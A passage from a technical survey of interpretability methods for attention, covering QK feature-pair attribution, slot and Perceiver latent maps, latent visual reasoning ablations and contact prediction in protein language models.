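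The same heads seem to check sums. In "18+5=23", the concordance heads attended from "23" to "5", because a feature at "23" for numbers five apart matched a "5" feature at the second number. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model first works out 23 and then compares it with the stated answer. They also checked the heads without an SAE. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ were mostly positive for the concordance heads and mostly negative for the discordance heads. Positive eigenvalues mean that similar content at the two positions tends to raise the attention score. This result makes it less likely that the pattern is a product of the SAE. It's not clear how many kinds of statement these heads can check.

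All four experiments show that the model's output depends on the features that QK attribution identified, but they mostly test the direction of the effect. Kamath and colleagues tried different steering strengths and recorded the model's responses. They did not predict the size of each change beforehand, which Madsen and colleagues' definition would require.

### Turning feature pairs into rules

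QK attribution explains one prompt at a time. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, used the same sum over feature pairs to look for rules that hold across texts. They trained an SAE on the output of every head in GPT-2 small and tried to predict when each output feature would be active. They describe three kinds of rule:

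- **Skip-gram rules.** A Canadian city followed later by "speaks" makes "English" more likely.
- **Absence rules.** "Montreal" followed later by "speaks" makes "English" less likely.
- **Counting rules.** The output depends on how often a word appears, or on whether it appears more often than another.

To find skip-gram rules for an output feature, Friedman and colleagues took the 100 source features that promote it most. For each of these, they took the 100 reading-side features that attend to it most, then ranked the 10,000 pairs and kept the best. A rule predicts that the output feature will be active whenever both members of a pair occur in the right order. They tested the rules on texts that activated a feature most strongly and on texts that did not activate it. About 100 rules were enough to describe most features well, though the rules did worse in later layers.

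This test is rather easy because it leaves out all the texts that activate a feature weakly. It also checks whether the rules predict an SAE feature, not whether they predict the model's next word.

The absence rules show why competition between positions matters. One feature in GPT-2 responds to "com" after "://", at the end of a web address. If "twitter" appears in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. A list of the feature's top examples would suggest it stands for web addresses, and readers could easily miss that addresses containing "twitter" were missing.

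More than a quarter of the features in the first layer had an absence rule. To test these rules, Friedman and colleagues took texts that contained a skip-gram pattern and added one to four copies of the distracting word at the beginning. The feature's average activation fell further with each copy. This is good evidence that the distracting words suppress the features, although the experiment covered only the first layer.

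The extraction method also assumes that a head copies the content of the feature that attracts its attention. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this is often untrue, and the head in the "gleam" example is a clear exception because it matched on rhyme but passed on something else.

### Comparing matching and mismatched keys

The methods described so far in this section, apart from ACC++, depend on an SAE, and a poor dictionary can produce misleading pairs. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, work directly with queries and keys. The researcher chooses a property, such as the category of a word, and collects many queries together with keys that match them on this property and keys that don't. The method then compares the average products of queries and keys in the two groups:

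$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{mismatch}]$$

Suppose queries and keys have just two coordinates. The first is +1 for fruit and −1 for animals, and the second encodes something unrelated. The average product of the first coordinates is 1 for matching keys and −1 for mismatched ones, so the difference is 2. Terms involving the second coordinate are the same in both groups and cancel out. $\Delta C$ therefore has one non-zero entry, which shows that the head compares categories along a single direction. In real heads the directions don't line up with the coordinates, so Lee and colleagues use a singular value decomposition to find the main directions in $\Delta C$. The rank of the property is the number of directions needed to account for 99 percent of $\Delta C$.

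They first tried this on heads they had trained to find an item that matched a query on two hidden variables. Since they had built the variables, they knew the correct ranks. The method recovered these ranks as long as the head had more dimensions than the two variables needed together. When the head had too few, it squeezed the variables together and the method no longer recovered their ranks. Exchanging the relevant parts of two keys moved all the attention from one item to the other, while exchanging random parts of the same size had much less effect. Few interpretability methods have been checked against a known answer, but a single small head with two variables is much simpler than anything in a language model.

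Lee and colleagues then studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B. In heads that pick out items of a requested category from a list, each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries) took up only one direction. Swapping two keys' components along these five directions moved much of the attention from, say, a fruit to an animal, far more than swapping along five random directions did. Some attention stayed on the original item, so the heads must also use something else.

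In a further test, prompts stated which box each of nine objects was in and then asked about one of them, such as the jam. A model can find the right box by the object's identity or by its place in the order. Order took up 2 or 3 directions and identity 9 or 10. Swapping either kind of information between two boxes moved part of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Because an attention score is linear in the query, Lee and colleagues could also split it into parts due to order and identity and an unexplained remainder. In the example they plot, order also raised the score of one wrong box and identity raised the score of another, which could easily be missed in the final attention weights.

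These interventions show that the chosen directions control where the heads attend. They don't show how much the model's answers depend on that attention, because the experiments measured only the attention itself. The method also finds only properties that someone thought to look for, so it could hardly have discovered the "twitter" rule unless a researcher had already suspected it.

### Proving something from an explanation

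An explanation that covers everything important about a model should let us prove facts about it. This is the idea behind compact proofs, which *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) applies to a crosscoder, a kind of SAE whose features describe many layers at once. We can always prove how well a model does on a dataset by running it on every example, but that requires the full computation and no understanding of the model. A good explanation should let us prove a nearly as accurate guarantee with much less computation.

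The proposed proof works through the model layer by layer. If $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ is the largest possible error of the crosscoder's description at one layer, the error at the next layer satisfies

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\, \varepsilon_{l-1} + t_l$$

where $K_l$ is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and $t_l$ is the new error from predicting the layer's output with the crosscoder. Part of $t_l$ arises because features interact, so that their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The paper uses this part as a measure of interaction. For each neuron in an MLP layer, it treats the feature with the largest contribution as the explanation and counts all the others as interactions.

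Penalising these interactions during training made the crosscoder much easier to summarise. In the middle of a small model that writes children's stories, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron preserved about 60 percent of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered, compared with 10 percent for an ordinary crosscoder. But the guarantee for the whole model is still too loose to be useful. If every layer could double the error, an error of 0.1 could grow to 1.6 after four layers, not counting any new errors added along the way.

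The paper takes only a first step towards explaining attention. It splits each query and key vector into the average for its position and a remainder specific to the text, which divides the attention score into four parts. The two averages together show whether the head generally prefers recent tokens. The average query and specific key show which tokens attract attention regardless of which token attends to them. The specific query and average key usually have little effect together, because they change all of a given query's scores by similar amounts. The part from the specific query and specific key breaks down into feature pairs, as in QK attribution.

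In the example shown, one of these pairs was much stronger than the others. This suggests that a short description of attention may be possible, but the paper doesn't yet have a proof for attention layers. For now, compact proofs are mainly useful as a standard that explanations of attention don't meet, and less useful for telling good explanations from bad ones.

### Splitting the weights themselves

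Bushnaq and colleagues look for interacting pairs in the model's weights instead of its activations. In the decomposition described in the previous section, a piece $c$ of the query weights reads one direction $v_c$ of the residual stream and writes a vector $u_c^h$ into the queries of each head $h$. A piece $c'$ of the key weights works in the same way, so each pair of pieces contributes the following to a score:

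$$(x_i \cdot v_c)\;\big(u_c^{h\top} R_\tau\, u_{c'}^{h}\big)\;(v_{c'} \cdot x_j)$$

This looks like a term in QK attribution except for $R_\tau$, a rotation that depends on the distance $\tau$ between the two positions. Many models use such rotations to represent position. Kamath and colleagues derived their formula for attention without them, though they say it can be extended. Including the rotation shows how the strength of a pair changes with distance. The pair behind attention to recent tokens, for example, is strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones.

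The layer that Bushnaq and colleagues studied most closely has 15 active query pieces and 48 active key pieces, which makes 720 possible pairs for all six heads together. One query piece responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". It typically affects the model's output when "it", "there" or "here" came earlier, as in "it is", but not after other pronouns, as in "she is". This is because it interacts strongly with only two key pieces, one that responds to "it" and another that responds mainly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Together, the three pieces detect constructions such as "it seems that" and "there is".

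The detector is crude, so a verb late in a text often attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Someone who saw only that attention edge might look for a connection in meaning that the model never made.

Bushnaq and colleagues use a second network to decide when a piece affects the output. It is trained to predict which pieces they can remove without changing the model's predictions. Their evidence for the "it is" detector comes mostly from the second network's predictions and from the scores, so it is less direct than the ablation they used for attention to recent tokens.

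They also examined what the heads in this layer pass on when they attend to recent tokens. Each head's value weights read from certain directions of the residual stream, and for most pairs of heads these directions overlapped no more than expected by chance. This is weak evidence that the heads copy different information from the same place. If so, heads that look alike in an attention map do different things, and ablating one of them could remove information that the others don't supply.

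An advantage of this approach over SAEs and transcoders is that its units depend less on dictionary size. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed eight times as many units, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The number of transcoder features in use rose roughly in line with dictionary size, partly because broad features split into narrower ones. A list of interacting SAE features may also change with dictionary size, even if the model's attention stays the same.

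Bushnaq and colleagues also tested the pieces more harshly than most features are tested. The model is supposed to need only about 205 of the roughly 10,000 active pieces on any given token, so they used an optimiser to search for the most damaging way to remove the others. They measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search but 25.3 after 160, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces matter a great deal.

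They argue that complete robustness may be too strict a requirement, because a thorough search can exploit random noise in parts of the model that normally do nothing. They suggest requiring robustness only to removals that someone might realistically carry out. That seems reasonable for studying a single behaviour, but it means their decomposition is faithful only for a limited family of interventions, and so far only in a model with 67 million parameters.

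## Does a map from latents to positions show what the latents contribute?

Most attention edges in the previous section connected one input position to another. A latent has no position in the input, so its attention map shows only which positions it reads from. Knowing what the latent contributes also requires knowing what information it holds after reading and whether the output depends on that information. Perceivers, slot-based classifiers and some recent vision-language models all use latents, but they differ in how much the map reveals about these two things.

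### Two ways of dividing attention

Write $s_{kj}$ for the score between latent $k$ and input position $j$. In a Perceiver, each latent divides its own attention among the positions:

$$A_{kj} = \frac{e^{s_{kj}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{kl}}}$$

In slot attention, the slots divide each position among themselves, and each slot then takes a weighted mean of what it has won:

$$B_{kj} = \frac{e^{s_{kj}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{mj}}}, \qquad W_{kj} = \frac{B_{kj}}{\sum_l B_{kl}}$$

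The table applies both rules to the same scores, for two latents (P and Q) and three positions.

| | Latent | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score $s$ | P | 1.79 | 1.10 | 0 |
| | Q | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Perceiver weight $A$ | P | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| | Q | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Slot share $B$ | P | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| | Q | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Slot weight $W$ | P | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
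| | Q | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Q reads most from position 1 when it is a Perceiver latent, but from position 3 when it is a slot, because P gets more of the attention weight than Q at the other two positions.

The maps also react differently when the scores change. *Perceiving Longer Sequences With Bi-Directional Cross-Attention Transformers* (Hiller, Ehinger and Drummond, 2024) describes a model that computes one table of scores and normalises it in both directions, so that latents read from tokens and tokens read from latents. Hiller et al. point out that adding a constant to all of one latent's scores leaves that latent's map unchanged but alters the tokens' maps. In the example, adding 1.10 to all of Q's scores keeps its Perceiver weights at 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, but raises its slot shares to 0.50, 0.50 and 0.75. A slot's territory can therefore grow even if its relative weighting of positions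 stays the same.

Both kinds of map cover only one step of the computation. After Perceiver latents read from the input, they exchange information through ordinary self-attention. Jaegle and colleagues got their best ImageNet results with 48 transformer blocks applied to the latents. By the end, any latent can hold information that another latent read from the input.

Slots start as random vectors and, in Locatello and colleagues' experiments, compete for positions over three rounds. In each round, a learned update combines what a slot has just read with what it already holds. The last round's map therefore leaves out anything the slot has kept from positions it has since lost. Because the shares at each position add up to 1, every part of the input, including irrelevant background, has to go to some slot.

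When Locatello and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct images, the decoder produced a separate image from each slot and then combined them. These separate images, which a classifier does not produce, show directly what each slot adds to the reconstruction. On simple computer-generated scenes, the resulting groupings scored 98.8 out of 100 for agreement with the true objects, but that score does not measure what each slot contributes.

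In some designs, later steps also use the map. *Invariant Slot Attention* (Biza, van Steenkiste and colleagues, 2023) computes each slot's location as the centre of its attention map and its size from the map's spread. If the three positions in the example lie at −1, 0 and 1, slot P's centre is at −0.125 and slot Q's is at 0.25. The model then encodes the image relative to those centres. Moving attention from one patch to another would therefore change what the slot receives, even if the two patches had identical values.

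### The same task can produce very different maps

The single-patch maps from the first section came from one of several training regimes in *Dynamic Query Selection for Fast Visual Perceiver*. All the models classified small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, each split into 64 patches.

| Training | Average maps of the queries | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 queries, all always in use | Each selects a single patch | 96.1 |
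| 16 queries, all always in use | Each covers a broad region | 84.6 |
| 64 queries, only the first few in use on many batches | The first covers much of the image, later ones smaller regions | 92.6 |

In the third regime, the first query was used in every batch and sometimes had to supply all the information alone. Its broad map reflects this training schedule. The maps are also averages over thousands of images, so a query that attended to a different patch in each image would have a broad map too.

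A latent with a clear map may add little. In the third model, the experimenters compared the queries' outputs on each image and dropped any query whose output was almost identical to an earlier one's. This removed about 15 of the 64 queries per image but lowered accuracy only from 92.6 to 92.4 percent. The dropped queries' maps would still have shown them reading from the image.

Huang, McKay and Durr (2026), in *DDxBasis*, compared competing and non-competing latents on photographs of skin lesions. Their classifier puts 12 competing slots on each layer of a frozen image encoder, and they also tried 12 queries that didn't compete. Average accuracy was nearly the same, at 74.5 percent with competition and 73.8 percent without it. The non-competing queries concentrated on about a quarter of the patches, while the slots covered all of them. Maps from different random starting points agreed more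 with competition (a score of 0.48) than without it (0.01). Slot maps are therefore easier to reproduce, but two models could divide an image in the same way and still use the pieces differently.

### What "faithful by design" guarantees

Some classifiers make each slot's share of the answer exact. Hong, Park and Pavlic (2023), in *Concept-Centric Transformers*, attach slots to an existing image network, called the backbone. The slots gather information from the backbone's features, and the image patches then attend to the slots. The score for class $i$ is a sum over slots:

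$$\text{score}_i = \sum_c \gamma_c\, \beta_{ci}$$

Here $\gamma_c$ is the average attention the patches give to slot $c$, and $\beta_{ci}$ is what the slot's value adds to the class per unit of attention. Hong and colleagues call the resulting explanations faithful by design, citing a proof for an earlier model of this kind, the Concept Transformer.

If a slot has $\gamma = 0.6$ and $\beta = 2$ for the class "gull", it adds 1.2 to that class's score, and setting its value to zero lowers the score by exactly 1.2. For this intervention, the explanation meets the agreement condition of Madsen and colleagues. But the formula doesn't predict what happens if someone changes the image, because that changes the contents of the slots.

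It also doesn't show where the 1.2 came from. Suppose the slot's map covers the bird's wing. A transformer backbone may already have moved information about the sea into the wing patches, so part of the slot's contribution could depend on the sea. The share would still be exact, but the highlighted region would be misleading. Reading a BiLSTM's attention to a position as attention to the word at that position has the same problem.

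Hong and colleagues train for plausibility separately. Where experts have labelled the relevant concepts, an extra term in the loss penalises the difference between the patches' attention $A$ and the pattern $H$ that the experts want:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}} = \|A - H\|_F^2$$

This makes the maps easier for people to understand. But since the training rewards agreement with experts, that agreement is poor evidence that a slot holds the concept in its label.

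DDxBasis applies the idea of an exact sum to medical diagnosis. Each of its 144 slots has a presence $g_u$ between 0 and 1 and a non-negative weight $W_{uk}$ for every diagnosis $k$. Leaving out constants, the score is

$$\text{score}_k = \sum_u g_u W_{uk}$$

Since 144 slots are too many to read, the method groups them into four to six axes, each contrasting two groups of diagnoses. It divides all of each slot's evidence among the axes, so the axes' contributions add up to the same score. One to three axes typically account for 80 percent of the evidence favouring the predicted diagnosis over the alternative.

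To show where this evidence lies in the image, Huang and colleagues spread each slot's contribution over the patches in proportion to its attention. The values in the resulting picture add up exactly to the axis's contribution, but they would do so with any weights that add up to 1. For example, if a slot contributes 2.0 and its weights on three patches are 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25, the patches get 0.75, 0.75 and 0.50. Weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 would give 0.2, 0.2 and 1.6, which also add up to 2.0. The exact total therefore doesn't show that the picture puts the evidence in the right place. Testing that would require changing those patches and checking whether the slot's contribution changes as predicted.

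Huang and colleagues tested the axes themselves more convincingly. They drew a green dot on 90 percent of the melanomas in the training set and on 5 percent of the other lesions. The model learned to use the dot, and its accuracy fell by 25.1 percentage points on test images where the dot appeared on the other diagnoses instead. The dot's effect was spread over 12 slots, but one end of a single axis carried 83 percent of the dot's evidence for melanoma. Removing that axis raised accuracy on the misleading images from 58.1 to 78.0 percent.

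This is good evidence that the axis encoded the shortcut and that the model depended on it. But the shortcut was unusually easy to recognise, and Huang and colleagues accept that an axis need not represent a single clinical variable.

### Swapping the contents of latents

Perceivers and DDxBasis pass the whole input through their latents, so the output has to depend on them as a group. In latent visual reasoning, a vision-language model generates a few vectors between two marker tokens before it answers, but it can still attend directly to the image while answering. Researchers commonly assume that these latents improve accuracy by storing visual evidence.

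Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Memory*, tested this assumption by changing the latents' contents separately from the markers around them. They call the latents "slots", although the latents don't compete for positions. They studied three methods, ILVR, Monet and their own MVH, each at two stages of training, on four benchmarks that require attention to fine visual detail. They trained MVH's latents to match summaries of the whole image and of regions relevant to the question, so these latents should store visual evidence if any do.

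First, they replaced the contents with zeros, random vectors or fixed vectors. Average accuracy across the benchmarks changed by at most 2.7 percentage points. The model doesn't normally generate vectors like these, but, as with Jain and Wallace's shuffled weights, this matters less when little changes.

They then blanked out the image and inserted latents that the same model had generated when it could see it. For MVH after its first stage of training, accuracy was 0.845 with the image, 0.228 without it and 0.276 with the inserted latents. The latents therefore recovered 7.8 percent of the gap:

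$$\frac{0.276 - 0.228}{0.845 - 0.228} \approx 0.078$$

This test used only 58 questions, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −15.2 to 28.6 percent, so it is weak evidence by itself.

Swapping latents between questions avoids unnatural vectors, because the replacements come from real runs. If latents store evidence for an answer, inserting another question's latents should sometimes make the model give that question's answer. The models gave the other question's answer in only 5.3 to 12.7 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for random guessing among four options. The result was similar when both questions were about the same image.

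However, 25 percent is too high a baseline. If a model ignores the swap, answers 70 percent of questions correctly and spreads its errors evenly, it will give any particular wrong answer 10 percent of the time. The observed rates are about what we would expect if the swapped contents had no effect, so the fact that they fall below chance needs no explanation.

The last of these tests removed the latents and kept only the markers. Guo and colleagues looked at the questions that a model answered correctly with latents and markers but incorrectly without either. In the MVH and ILVR settings, the markers alone were enough to answer 78 to 100 percent of these questions correctly, depending on the benchmark. Monet's figures were lower, at 0 to 90 percent, but two of its groups contained only two questions.

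Changing the markers could lower accuracy far more than changing the latents. Setting the markers to zero lowered average accuracy by 58.5 percentage points for the first stage of MVH and by 65.1 points for the first stage of ILVR, but by less than 2 points for the second stage of ILVR and both stages of Monet. On one benchmark, the first-stage MVH and ILVR models almost always got stuck generating one block of latents after another. With the markers unchanged, all six settings had similar accuracy on that benchmark, so accuracy alone would not have revealed how differently they used the markers.

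The latents can still be useful. When Guo and colleagues replaced MVH's markers with unfamiliar tokens, accuracy fell sharply, but placing latents between those tokens recovered much of it. The latents may allow the model more computation or help it direct its attention by adding positions, even if their contents matter little.

### Testing whether the location matters

In later layers of MVH and ILVR, attention to the image was much more concentrated at the latents than at the answer. A map of this attention could easily look like the model inspecting the relevant object. To find out whether the location mattered, Guo and colleagues removed both the latents and the markers, then changed how the answer tokens distributed their attention over the image. They kept the total attention to the image the same and compared three distributions:

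- the distribution the model had used at its latents
- an equally concentrated distribution over random places
- a distribution over the patches that contained the target.

They again used only questions that the model answered correctly with latents but incorrectly without them. The table shows the percentage of these questions that each intervention recovered.

| Setting | Questions | Attention from latents | Random places | Correct patches |
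|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVH, first stage | 45 | 47 | 42 | 60 |
| MVH, second stage | 18 | 39 | 33 | 56 |
| ILVR, first stage | 78 | 36 | 33 | 49 |

The transplanted attention recovered only 3 to 6 percentage points more of the questions than attention to random places, and the confidence intervals for all three differences include zero. The random control matters because the model had initially answered every question in the test wrongly. On a four-option question, switching at random to one of the other options would be right a third of the time, so a recovery of 36 to 47 percent is not strong support for the map by itself. The samples are too small to rule out a modest benefit from the latents' choice of location. Even attention to the correct patches recovered only about 50 to 60 percent of the questions, so the latents' benefit probably doesn't come entirely from directing attention.

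### When do answers depend on the latents?

Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, found a similar lack of dependence on the latents in four methods, including their own, LanteRn. They replaced the latents with zeros, noise or latents computed from an unrelated image, or skipped them. On the two benchmarks they studied first, every model's accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points of normal under at least one uninformative replacement. On a third dataset, supplying latents computed from the correct part of the image improved accuracy by at most 4 points.

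They also measured the share of attention going to the latents from the tokens generated just after them. In Monet after reinforcement learning, this share was 1.92 percent for the model's own latents and 7.08 percent for latents set to zero. Zeroing also raised the share in the other two models they measured, from 0.46 to 2.23 percent in LanteRn and from 4.02 to 5.20 percent in LVR. It changed Monet's accuracy by no more than 2 points on the three main datasets. More attention to a latent didn't mean that it contained more useful information. The zeroed latents may have acted as attention sinks, though Viveiros and colleagues didn't test this.

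Some newer models seem to depend more on what their latents contain. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports that in its model, ReaLVR, the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.70 to 0.59 when the eight latents that the answer attended to most were replaced. The drop was larger than in Monet or two versions of LVR. This would show that attention had picked out the right latents only if replacing the least-attended ones lowered the probability less.

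In *UniVLR* (2026), setting the latents to zero lowered one benchmark score from 58.8 to 53.2, and repeating the first latent in place of the others lowered another from 78.8 to 73.0. These drops are not much larger than some of those in *Beyond Visual Memory*, where replacing MVH's contents lowered the score on a single benchmark by up to 4.1 points. The contents therefore seem to matter at least sometimes, although each model kept most of its accuracy after the changes.

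Viveiros and colleagues convincingly explain why the earlier models could do without the contents of their latents. In training, those latents mostly represented a cropped part of an image the model could already see. When the researchers hid that part from LanteRn during training and supplied it only through the latents, the model learned to depend on them. It scored 75 percent with the correct latents and 59 to 61 percent with uninformative ones. When trained with the whole image visible, it scored 78 to 80 percent whichever latents it received.

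They also trained LanteRn on a puzzle that requires rotating Tetris-like shapes, using latents computed from a picture of the rotated shape. With these latents, the model solved 86 percent of the puzzles, compared with 25 to 30 percent when the latents were uninformative. When it had to generate its own latents, it solved only 33 percent, close to the 25 percent expected by chance. The generated latents were nearly the same for every puzzle, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. This model's answers did depend on its latents, but the latents it generated contained little information that could help it solve the puzzles.

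## What do protein models show, where the true interactions are known?

Protein models can be partly checked against known interactions. No such record exists of which positions a latent should read from, or which earlier word a head should attend to. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which 20 kinds are common, and each link is called a residue. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that can bring together residues hundreds of places apart. A contact map records which pairs of residues touch in the folded protein. Researchers usually count two residues as touching if they lie within 8 ångströms (less than a millionth of a millimetre) of each other, and they leave out pairs that are close together in the chain anyway. Experiments have determined the structures of many proteins, so researchers can check a model's map of pairs against a measured one.

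This check tests whether a map matches the protein, but not whether the map shows how the model makes its predictions or whether the model's output depends on the mapped structure. Researchers have tested all three claims on protein models, with different results.

### Reading contacts out of a language model

Protein language models learn by filling in masked residues, much as BERT learns by filling in masked words. Their training data contains no 3D protein structures, but information about which residues touch should still help them. If two residues touch, a change in one often requires a compensating change in the other, so the two tend to vary together across related proteins, which biologists call coevolution. A model can therefore predict a masked residue better when its partner is unmasked.

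In *BERTology Meets Biology*, Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020) looked for contacts in the attention maps of five such models. For each head, they took the attention weights above 0.3 and calculated what percentage connected two residues in contact. The figure was 63.2 percent for the best head of a model called ProtBert-BFD, while only 1.3 percent of all residue pairs are in contact. They excluded attention to the separator token, one of BERT's attention sinks, corrected for having searched many heads, and compared the results with randomly shuffled attention weights. The results are strong evidence that the attention of some heads corresponds to contacts in the protein. Vig and colleagues described their analysis as "purely associative" and did not offer it as an explanation of the models' predictions.

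A second method ignores attention and changes the input instead. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, call it the categorical Jacobian. They replace residue $i$ with each possible amino acid $a$ and record how much the model's score for every amino acid $b$ changes at every other position $j$:

$$J_{i,a,j,b} = \text{score}_j(b \mid i \to a) - \text{score}_j(b)$$

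For each pair of positions this gives a table of 20 by 20 numbers. After subtracting averages, they reduce each table to a single strength:

$$S_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_{a,b} J_{i,a,j,b}^2}$$

A final correction lowers the scores of positions that seem to interact with everything. The pairs with the highest scores are the predicted contacts.

The usual measure of success is precision, which for a protein with $L$ residues is the share of true contacts among the $L/2$ highest-scoring pairs that are far apart in the chain. Zhang and colleagues applied the method to the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2, a family of protein language models from Meta. Average precision on 1,431 proteins was 0.80. A classical statistical method that needs a set of related proteins reached 0.67, and a predictor trained on known contacts reached 0.87. Very small changes to the input did not work as well as replacing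 the amino acid completely, so gradients would again be a poor guide to what a model depends on.

Computing the Jacobian for a protein of 300 residues takes about 5,700 runs of the model. Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, found that a single run is usually enough to predict contacts. The method ranks a model's heads by how well they predict contacts in ten proteins of known structure, then averages the attention maps of the ten best heads. To exclude test proteins with close relatives in the training data, Thorstenson started with 553 recently published structures and kept only the 56 that passed a similarity filter. Of these, 39 were long enough. Ten were used to choose the heads and the other 29 to test the method.

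| Model | Best single head | Ten heads averaged | Categorical Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 650M parameters | 0.396 | 0.459 | 0.369 |
| ESM-2, 3B parameters | 0.347 | 0.463 | 0.369 |
| ProtT5-XL | 0.354 | 0.418 | 0.359 |
| ESM-1b | 0.340 | 0.348 | 0.289 |

ProtT5-XL doesn't provide the scores that the Jacobian needs, so its figure comes from a variant of the Jacobian that measures changes in the hidden vectors. The average beat the Jacobian for all four models, but these are not four independent results, because the models were tested on the same 29 proteins.

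On an older benchmark, however, the Jacobian did slightly better than averaging heads for the smallest ESM-2 model (0.234 against 0.211), and the two methods scored almost the same for a newer model, ESMC. Neither method worked on two ProGen2 models, which read proteins in only one direction. On the larger one, averaging ten heads reached a precision of just 0.112. Thorstenson suspects that models need to read in both directions to represent contacts in their attention, but the ProGen2 models also differ from the others in architecture and training data.

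The older benchmark also greatly overstated how well both methods work. On the new proteins, precision was 30 points lower for the averaged heads and 36 points lower for the Jacobian. Some of this drop is probably because the new proteins are harder, so the drop is an upper limit on how much precision came from training on similar sequences. Even a comparison with known facts can therefore overstate a map's accuracy if the model was trained on the test cases.

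Identifying the useful heads requires information from outside the attention maps, in this case ten known protein structures. The same was true of the language models that Cohen-Wang and colleagues studied. Choosing heads this way doesn't show whether the model needs them. In the single-cell models that Kendiukhov examined, ablating up to 50 of the heads that best matched known gene regulation caused no significant loss of performance, while ablating random heads did.

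### Does an accurate contact map mean that the model uses coevolution?

Classical methods calculate contacts from coevolution. They line up many related proteins in a table, one per row, and look for columns that vary together. The best-known methods fit a Potts model, which has one set of numbers for how common each amino acid is in each column and another for how strongly each pair of columns is coupled. The categorical Jacobian has the same form as these couplings, and applying it to a Potts model returns them exactly. This suggests, but does not establish, that a language model with accurate contacts has learned to do the same calculation.

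Zhang and colleagues found signs that protein models do something closer to looking up remembered fragments. They examined 18 isoforms, versions of a protein that lack a piece because the cell has edited the gene's message differently. One isoform of human myoglobin lacks two of the protein's helices. ESMFold, a predictor built on ESM-2, gave the rest almost the same shape as in the complete protein, with an average deviation of 0.81 ångströms. That shape would expose water-repelling residues that the missing helices normally cover, so the isoform is unlikely to fold that way. AlphaFold2, which uses an alignment of related proteins, made the same mistake. A model that had learned the physics of folding should have predicted a different shape.

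They then masked a whole protein except for two short segments that touch, and gradually revealed more of it. Revealing the residues next to the segments restored the predicted contacts about three times as effectively as revealing the same number of residues at random. For half of the nearby pairs, about 16 residues on each side were enough. The contacts often reappeared suddenly. In one starch-binding protein, ESM-2 predicted no contact between two helices when 13 extra residues were revealed on each side, but predicted the complete contact with 14. This suggests that the model identifies pairs of local segments and retrieves stored information about how they fit together. The test resembles ESM-2's training, which also used masked proteins but never masked nearly so much at once.

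Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, tested the coevolution account more directly by renaming the amino acids. They chose a random rule, such as writing F for every D and P for every K, and applied it to every protein in a family. Suppose that in two columns of the alignment, half of the proteins have D and K and the other half K and D. After the renaming, they have F and P or P and F. Each column still determines the other completely, so any method that uses only the statistical dependence between columns must return the same contacts.

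The proof is short for the version of the Potts model that inverts a covariance matrix. If $C$ is the covariance of the amino acids in all columns and $\lambda$ is a small constant, the coupling between columns $i$ and $j$ is the block $W_{ij}$ of the matrix $W = (C + \lambda I)^{-1}$. Renaming the amino acids only reorders the rows and columns of each block. If $P$ is the matrix that does the reordering, then

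$$W'_{ij} = P^\top W_{ij}\, P, \qquad \|W'_{ij}\| = \|W_{ij}\|$$

The contact score depends on the size of the block, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Reordering the entries doesn't change this size. The proof holds only if the method treats all amino acids alike and leaves the gap symbol unchanged. Batra and Keluskar confirmed that the scores changed when they broke either condition.

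The language models failed the test. The table shows the share of each model's original top contacts that it still predicted after the renaming. In the last column, names were swapped only between chemically similar amino acids, such as D and E or K and R. Five of the 20 amino acids have no close partner, so their names stayed the same.

| Model | 2 renamed at random | 6 at random | 10 at random | All 20 at random | 15 within similar groups |
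|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 650M parameters | 0.702 | 0.354 | 0.100 | 0.015 | 0.655 |
| MSA Transformer | 0.775 | 0.471 | 0.244 | 0.147 | 0.536 |
| AMPLIFY, 120M parameters | 0.559 | 0.222 | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0.414 |
| Potts (inverse covariance) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For ESM-2, 0.015 is about the level expected by chance. Its contacts on the protein ubiquitin also became mostly wrong, with precision falling from 0.737 to 0.053, while the Potts model's stayed at 0.316. The result also holds without the categorical Jacobian. ESM-2's trained contact predictor kept only 0.028 of its contacts after random renaming, but 0.793 after renaming within groups. Larger models did no better with random names.

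To control for the possibility that random renaming simply changes more of the sequence than renaming within groups, Batra and Keluskar changed the same 76 of the 104 positions in the protein cytochrome c in different ways. Renaming within groups preserved 0.699 of the contacts, while substituting random amino acids preserved 0.013. The difference therefore came from which amino acids replaced the originals. They give figures for this control on only one protein. On a small protein called protein G, even renaming within groups preserved only 0.071 of the contacts.

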